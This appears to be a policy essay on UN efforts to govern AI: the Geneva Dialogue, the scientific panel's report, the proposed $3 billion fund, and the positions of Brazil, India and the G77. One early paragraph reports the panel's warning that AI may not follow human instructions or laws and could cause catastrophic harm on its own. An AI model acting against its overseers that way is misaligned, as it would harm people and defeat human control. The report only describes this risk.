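The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Ressa described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because all 40 experts had to accept them.

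Several findings support Brazil's view that developing countries need more than access to other people's products. The group studying the economy found that a country can have AI tools without the data, skills or institutions to benefit from them. The group on security reported that gaps in local data make it hard to predict how models will fail in the Global South. Ressa gave an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Free access to such a system could leave a hospital there worse off.

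The panel also looked at dangers that Lula had said less about. Bengio told the delegates that no known technique can guarantee that AI will follow human instructions or laws. According to UN Geneva's *AI Governance*, the panel warned of "catastrophic harm", caused either by people misusing AI or by AI on its own.

The report does not recommend policies. Tanner and colleagues explain that the co-chairs thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The lack of recommendations makes it easier for governments that disagree about rules to accept the same findings. It also fits Lula's complaint in February that the UN produces excellent diagnoses but lacks the remedy.

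### What governments said and decided in Geneva

More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Far more countries attended than had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, though about 30 UN members sent no delegation.

The United States took part at working level, five months after Kratsios singled out the Dialogue for criticism. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, is a senior adviser in the White House office that Kratsios leads. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Washington had decided against a boycott, but taking part did not mean it had accepted a UN role in making rules.

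India sent a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, to the Dialogue. Before the meeting, its foreign ministry called it "a unique opportunity to advance international governance" of AI, as long as it complemented other efforts, according to *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). India praised the UN process in July, although the declaration it had drafted for the February summit did not mention that process.

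Brazil and India both belong to the Group of 77, or G77, a UN alliance of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks together with China. Uruguay delivered the group's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). At a preparatory meeting in January, the group had stressed the shortage of digital infrastructure and skills and asked for a strong focus on governments, according to the South Centre brief. Many other developing countries therefore share Brazil's wish for states to lead.

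But the G77's statement does not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom, as *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out. Neither does the statement from a group on AI capacity-building that China leads with Zambia. Brazil includes such language in its own AI bill. Uruguay, which read the G77's statement, referred to human rights law in its own national statement, so it evidently cared about the subject but could not, or did not, get it into the G77's text.

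The preparations for Geneva also support the case for admitting people outside government. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If only states had taken part, safety would probably have received less attention.

Civil society also gave Brazil some of its bluntest support. Two coalitions with many members in the Global South complained that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Brazil would lose these useful allies in a forum open only to governments.

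The Dialogue adopted no rules. Xinhua reported that it had called for an inclusive global governance system, but the main written outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI's promise for development, provided that countries build the capacity to use it;
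- the need to close gaps in computing power, data and skills;
- respect for human rights, especially the protection of children;
- more international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement".

Under the last of these, the co-chairs describe the UN as "a distinctive convening platform". Brazil had asked for the UN to have a much bigger role, leading the writing of rules. The summary also uses the word that Görgen and Dias had objected to in the New Delhi Declaration, so moving the discussion to the UN did not remove it.

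### The $3 billion fund

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked at the New Delhi summit for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The idea came from his advisory body on AI, and he had included it in a 2025 report to the General Assembly on voluntary financing, according to the South Centre brief.

In Geneva five months later, Guterres said he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations for the fund. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the fund had opened or that any government had pledged money to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

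Even if fully funded, the $3 billion fund would be less than Brazil alone plans to spend on AI. If 130 developing countries shared it equally, each would get about $23 million, less than a tenth of what Ghana has promised for one computing centre. The South Centre brief puts the lower end of data-centre prices in Asia and the Pacific at $5 million to $6 million per megawatt. At those prices, the whole fund could build 500 to 600 megawatts, well under half the data-centre capacity India already had in 2025.

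The money would go much further on skills and data. A few million dollars could pay for a large set of medical translations in Tigrinya, for instance, which companies have little commercial reason to collect. But contributions would be voluntary, and a similar Digital Solidarity Fund that came out of the World Summit on the Information Society in 2005 raised very little.

For now, the UN mostly offers training, advice and information. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for a new UN-supported network on AI skills, and an online hub helps officials find courses and fellowships. The hub also shows that the effort is scattered. Only 87 of the 623 capacity-building initiatives across the UN system involve more than one UN body, according to a UNESCO official quoted in the United Nations transcript.

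### Slow and easy to ignore, but open to everyone

The Dialogue will meet again ten months after its first session. Tanner and colleagues cite the panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months. That length could therefore double twice between one two-day meeting and the next. The UN has still moved faster than it did with the internet, which had been in homes for about a decade before the first world summit on it.

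Binding rules would take longer. A UN tax convention is the most relevant example for Brazil, because one of its first protocols is meant to cover income from cross-border digital services. The General Assembly voted to pursue the convention in 2023, and negotiators hope to finish in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, but they continued without it. If they succeed, the convention may do more than either AI body to address Lula's complaint about income leaving the country.

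The American walkout also illustrates the more serious objection, that the countries with the technology can ignore the UN. In 2017, 122 states adopted a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state, including India, has joined it. The United States and China could likewise stay out of an AI treaty, though it might still affect their companies. Unlike a nuclear power, an AI company might need customers in Brazil, and Brazil could apply the treaty's rules to anyone selling there.

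Supporters of the UN route reply that no other forum gives every state a seat. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a UN report from 2024 counted 118 countries that belonged to none of the main initiatives for governing AI, and just seven, all of them developed, that belonged to every one. The figure is becoming outdated, since 90 countries have now endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. But Ghana, Uganda and South Africa have not, and all three have a right to speak at the Dialogue.

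A seat matters most to governments that cannot act alone. If Ghana's regulator asked an American company to test its chatbot for child safety, the company could dismiss the request as one small country's demand, or withdraw from Ghana. Either would be harder if most countries had agreed on the same test. In Geneva, Guterres proposed a similar pledge, under which companies would commit to testing any system that children can reach. The pledge would be voluntary, so governments would still need national laws to enforce testing.

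According to the EJIL: Talk! article, access to AI technology is the subject most likely to produce commitments at the UN, because it fits the organisation's work on development. Such commitments would help with the part of Brazil's agenda that India shares. Limits on large companies are much less likely, because the United States would oppose them and the G77 has made capacity its priority.

### Linking the summits to the UN

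The South Centre, whose members include Brazil and India, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". In their earlier policy brief, written in a personal capacity, Narayanan and Danish proposed connecting the AI summits to the UN process instead of choosing between them.

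They want governments to review what past summits promised and delivered before the next one meets in Geneva in 2027. The Dialogue would then use evidence from the panel to help coordinate the summits' projects and avoid duplication. Hosts would set aside money so that people from developing countries could attend. From its third session, the Dialogue would meet in the Global South, where visas and travel are less of an obstacle for many participants.

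The panel has too little evidence from poorer countries. AI companies promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so the panel could request this data and report each year which companies had supplied it. No company would have to comply, but breaking the promise would be more embarrassing than it is now.

The New Delhi summit declaration mentions neither the panel nor the Dialogue, although the Dialogue's co-chairs held a consultation on the sidelines. Narayanan and Danish therefore overstate the connection when they say the summit was already "clearly linked" to the UN's work. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis calls the declaration's omission "particularly striking". Marília Maciel thinks it risks weakening the UN's efforts, according to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion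 and fragmentation*.

Komaitis also wants Geneva to settle whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or a mixture. The South Centre proposal would not do that, because it links voluntary summits to a forum that cannot bind anyone. The proposal could also work against Brazil if the New Delhi text became a starting point at the UN, since that text favours voluntary measures led by industry. Brazil would do better to push for the annual checks on promises and resist bringing the New Delhi wording into the UN.

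Switzerland is well placed to try the idea because it hosted the first Dialogue and will host the next summit. It could mention the UN bodies in that summit's declaration if the United States did not object. Moving the Dialogue to the Global South is harder because the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session. Brazil could ask for one when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Approval would require a majority in the Assembly but not American consent.
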